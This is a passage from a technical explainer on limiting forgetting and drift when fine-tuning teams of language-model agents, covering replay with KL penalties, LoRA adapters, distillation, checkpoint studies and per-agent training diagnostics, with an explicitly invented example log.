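If the agents share weights, a loose limit for one role allows larger changes to the model that all the others use, so separate limits make most sense with separate adapters or models. The agent with the most to learn may also be the one whose changes disrupt the others most. An orchestrator has to learn unusual ways of delegating, but every other agent reads its messages, so a large update to it changes all their inputs at once. Giving the orchestrator a looser limit would then require generating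 new conversations before the other agents train.

Agents in a team can also change too little. Liao and colleagues list inactive agents among the difficulties of applying single-agent methods directly to a team. If the orchestrator rarely calls an agent, that agent produces few messages to learn from, so widening its clip range would make little difference.

None of the multi-agent experiments described so far measures the full trade-off. Those that varied a clip range or trust region either used networks with no pretrained abilities or didn't test each agent's general skills. Lazaridou and colleagues came closest, but they used a KL penalty instead of a clip. The penalty slightly lowered a speaker's success with its training partner and raised its success with people. To measure the full trade-off in language-model teams, an experiment would need to vary each agent's limit and record both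 the team's improvement and every agent's performance on tasks outside its role.

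## What can be added to clipping, and how is drift checked?

Clipping acts only on text from the new task, so an agent can lose an ability that the task never uses, and the loss won't affect the training objective. Engineers can protect such abilities more directly by continuing to train the agent on text that uses them, limiting which weights can change, or having the agent learn from an earlier version of itself.

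### Replay

Replay mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the new training. The model can simply practise predicting this text, or a KL penalty can hold its predictions on the text close to the original model's:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{replay}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the usual reference penalty, this one measures drift on old text, where the model does not need to change.

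Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a KL penalty on replay text nearly eliminated forgetting in small models, and that the model's own output worked as well as real pretraining data. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue from there. A KL penalty on either this text or public text resembling the original data almost entirely prevented losses on science and general-knowledge tests. Training the model to predict the public text without the KL penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model then had a second new kind of text to learn.

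*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports nearly the opposite about replay text. Training on public web text helped considerably, but training on text generated by the model made little difference because that text was too repetitive. The table averages results over four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained with small adapters. The replay runs used one replay example for each new example.

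| Added to training | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The penalty here applies to the new task's examples, unlike Marek and colleagues' penalty. Adding a KL term to replay helped in both papers, so it seems safer than replay alone.

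Adding one replay example per new example doubles the computation. Tripling the amount of replay reduced the loss only from 2.8 to 2.0 points at β = 0.001. The KL term requires the original model's predictions, which normally means keeping a second model in memory. With adapters, engineers can instead get these predictions by switching the adapter off.

Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. After Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn more Spanish only by losing English. The same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, so a team of such models may have to lose some existing abilities to gain new ones.

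When there is room, replay may also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, report that replay improved the success of 8-billion-parameter models at navigating websites by 4.5%. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model using adapters, with replay making up 22% of the examples. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on command-line tasks and from 93.6% to 94.0% on grade-school maths. Drayson compares the trained model only with the original, so the effect of replay can't be separated from the effects of the adapters and the low learning rate.

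These experiments all used supervised training. For reinforcement learning, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes a method that replays general data and automatically adjusts the weight of each objective. In models that read images and text, it preserved general knowledge and improved reasoning. For multi-agent training, the replay data should probably include ordinary requests without a role description, since training in one role may not preserve the model's abilities outside it.

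### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common kind of adapter. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a change to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. But their product can change every entry of W, so a small adapter can still change the model's behaviour a lot.

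The 15.4-point loss in the table above came from training adapters less than 0.5% as large as the model on only 1,000 examples per task. On general tests, the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning. The learning rate was 100 times the one Liao and colleagues used for MARFT, so the MARFT adapters may well have forgotten much less. In Marek and colleagues' maths experiment, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

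Other results favour adapters. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes reinforcement learning on maths with 14-billion-parameter models. Training all the weights cut accuracy on AIME problems, with the model's long reasoning mode turned on, from 45.8% to 22.2%. A model trained with LoRA scored 46.7%, but it had trained for only 100 steps, while the model with all weights trained had run for 200, so training length may explain some of the difference. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six kinds of adapter and finds that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, a LoRA run with an unusually high learning rate forgot the most.

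Training adapters works almost as well as full fine-tuning, at least on some tasks. In *SRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for long reasoning problems, LoRA adapters reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024 with about a third of the GPU memory.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, explain why limiting the size of a change isn't enough. If the model is at its best on the old tasks, a small change Δ in the weights raises the old tasks' loss by about

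$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where H measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for another. Moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty inside the adapter, which reduced forgetting while the model still learned maths well. Estimating importance requires examples of the abilities to protect, so this penalty may miss an ability that nobody thought to include.

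### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In the on-policy version, the student generates the text and the teacher provides its probabilities at each position. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, usually KL(student ‖ teacher).

Forgetting seems to depend on both the source of the training text and the order of the KL divergence. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two orders when training agents, with tests of instruction following and open-ended answers. Students of both sizes fell below their original scores on both tests with KL(teacher‖student) and rose above them with KL(student‖teacher). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on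 a programming task, while imitating the teacher's finished answers caused more forgetting.

Distillation doesn't always prevent losses in general abilities. In *Continuous Context Management* (2026), adding distillation to GRPO substantially reduced these losses in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on online shopping, but the model still lost 5.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the differences were smaller, and GRPO without distillation did best on one of the three general tests.

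### Forgetting in tool-using agents

Researchers usually save many checkpoints during a training run and discard all but the best. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (November 2026) studied what the discarded checkpoints could do. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps to answer questions using a search tool, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They tested all 100 checkpoints on the same held-out questions.

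The last checkpoint solved 2,808 questions, but 4,553 questions had each been solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints. The last one therefore failed on at least 1,745 of these, or 38%. Some of this gap may reflect luck. If every checkpoint had an independent 3% chance of solving a question, at least three of the 100 would solve it 58% of the time. The count is better evidence that checkpoints differ than that the model ever reliably mastered all 4,553 questions. The same kind of gap appeared in four other domains.

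To recover lost abilities, Bian and colleagues trained a student model that started from the best checkpoint, with all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers. They repeatedly chose the teacher that solved the most questions the student still missed, giving extra weight to questions that stayed unsolved. The student learned only from its own failed attempts, and only on questions the teacher solved more often than the student did.

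| Task | Model | Before training | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Search | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 38.8 | 46.2 |
| Search | Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Maths with Python | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Online shopping | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| Simulated science | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Household tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 |

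Most of the gain on the two main search benchmarks disappeared without the rules that filtered what the student learned from. Merging the checkpoints' weights, with no further training, achieved about half of the full gain, so engineers could try that first.

Distillation also caused new forgetting. In the Qwen3-4B run, the student regained 60 of 2,000 questions but lost 45 it had previously solved. The net gain of 15 is small enough to be due to chance, and it came from the checkpoint that scored highest on those same questions.

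The method needs storage for every checkpoint and computation to test them. If the filters keep a fifth of the student's attempts, filling a batch of 256 takes 1,280 attempts by the student and 1,280 by the teacher.

The study measured losses within the training domain, not losses of pretrained abilities. Its teachers had all trained on the same task, so they may have lost the same general skills. Engineers could protect those skills by using the reference model as the teacher on general prompts, which amounts to on-policy replay with a KL term.

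### Before training a team

Before training, engineers should record each agent's baseline scores on tasks unrelated to the team's work, such as general knowledge, instruction following, programming and refusing harmful requests. They should test each agent both alone and with its role description and a typical team conversation, because it might keep an ability in one setting and lose it in the other.

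The tests need to be varied because an average can hide a large loss. *CapTrack* (2026), which presents a broad test suite for forgetting, reports that GRPO training on legal text lowered scores by about 4% on average, but unevenly across abilities. Engineers should also save the model's answer to every question. In the Qwen3-4B run above, the average rose by 0.75 points despite the 45 lost questions.

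The test settings have to stay the same. Verma warns that a model can look fine when it answers directly and much worse when it reasons at length, and that a change in how the software formats prompts can look like forgetting. On a test of 500 questions, a fall of 2 points could be due to chance.

### During training

Engineers should log five quantities for each agent, because a team average can hide trouble in one of them.

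- **KL from the old policy.** Measure it after the last gradient step on each batch.
- **KL from the reference policy.** Measure it on the agent's own messages and also on a fixed set of general texts. Verma recommends a check on fixed neutral text every 25 to 50 steps, and puts the cost of a full set of such internal measurements at about 9% of training time.
- **Share of clipped tokens.** Count the tokens whose gradient the clip removed. A high share at the start of a batch suggests that the generator and trainer disagree. In one of Verma's tests, compressing the generator's weights to 4 bits put 18.6% of token ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.
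- **Entropy.** A fall isn't always bad. Verma describes runs in which entropy fell while held-out scores kept rising. It can also rise and fall repeatedly in agents that use tools, a pattern that *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) attributes partly to gradients that interfere with one another.
- **Gradient size.** One agent's spike, like the one in Feng and colleagues' search team, also raises the combined gradient, so the total doesn't reveal which agent is responsible.

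Published alarm levels are only a starting point. To keep training stable, *DICE* (2026), a paper on a method for training teams, recommends 0.05 for KL from the old policy and 0.3 for KL from the reference. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' supervised runs, helpfulness had nearly collapsed by a KL of 0.3 per token, so an alarm meant to protect abilities should probably go off much earlier. KL values also depend on the prompts, the order in which the two policies are compared, and whether KL is measured per token or per message.

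### At intervals

About every 50 batches, engineers should repeat the ability tests and have people, or a model that never trains with the team, read a sample of messages and act on them. For example, a reader given the reasoner's plan should try to solve the problem from it. Asking readers only whether a message is fluent would miss meanings that are private to the team.

Frozen partners allow a similar test with fewer resources. Engineers can pair the trained reasoner with the actor as it was before training, then compare this pair's score with the original pair's. If the original actor does worse with the new plans than with the old ones, the plans have become less useful outside the team.

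Engineers can also run the inter-seed cross-play test described earlier. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five random seeds did about as well with partners from other seeds as with partners from their own, so there was no sign of private conventions. Training a language-model team five times would be expensive, so engineers may have to settle for two runs.

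### A worked log

The numbers below are invented. They describe a reasoner with its own adapter, trained alongside an actor on maths problems. The KL values are per token. The old policy is the first argument in one row, and the current policy is the first argument in the other.

| Invented log for the reasoner | Start | Batch 50 | Batch 100 | Batch 150 | Batch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖current) | – | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
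| KL(current‖reference) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Clipped tokens | – | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Entropy | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient size | – | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Team's maths score | 48 | 57 | 63 | 66 | 67 |
| Instruction following, alone | 74 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Maths score with the original actor | 48 | 53 | 55 | 51 | 46 |

The KL from the reference has climbed to 0.24, more than twice the sum of the 200 per-batch values, which is roughly 0.10. This suggests that successive updates mostly pushed in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The team's score and the KL per batch both look healthy, so an engineer who watched only those would miss the drift.

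Instruction following was within the noise at batch 100 but clearly lower by batch 150. The original actor was also doing worse with the new plans by then, though the team's score was still rising. The reasoner is therefore probably losing a general ability and writing plans that suit only its current partner. Verma calls the combination of rising reward, rising KL from the reference and falling held-out scores "reference drift", and usually sees it between steps 100 and 300.

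It would be best to return to batch 100, which lowers the team score by 4 points but regains 12 points of instruction following. Training could then continue with a KL term added and instruction-following examples replayed. The plans need a separate fix, such as including the frozen original actor among the reasoner's training partners.

Narrowing the clip range would do little to reduce drift, since fewer than 1% of tokens reach the clipping limit and the drift comes from many small updates. Resetting the reference model would lower the measured KL without restoring the lost ability.

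Other patterns call for different responses.

| Pattern in the log | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the old policy jumps and many tokens are clipped | Updates are too large, or the generator and trainer disagree | Compare their probabilities before the first step, then lower the learning rate or take fewer steps per batch |
| No tokens are ever clipped | The clip is inactive | Rely on another protection, and don't credit clipping for good scores |
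| KL from the reference climbs but unrelated scores hold | The change may be confined to the task | Continue, and test a wider range of abilities |
| KL from the reference is flat but an unrelated score falls | The KL prompts miss the change, or the test or the agent's instructions changed | Check the settings, then measure KL on text like the failed test |
| Entropy falls and held-out scores stall | The agent has stopped trying alternatives | Raise the upper clip limit, or use problems with more varied results |
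| One agent's gradient spikes | Its rewards don't match the team's average | Normalise advantages separately for each agent |
| Scores fall only when the agent is in its role | The role description or its partners' messages are interfering | Test it with the original messages before changing its weights |

Agents that share all their weights must return to an earlier checkpoint together, because returning only one would require splitting the model.
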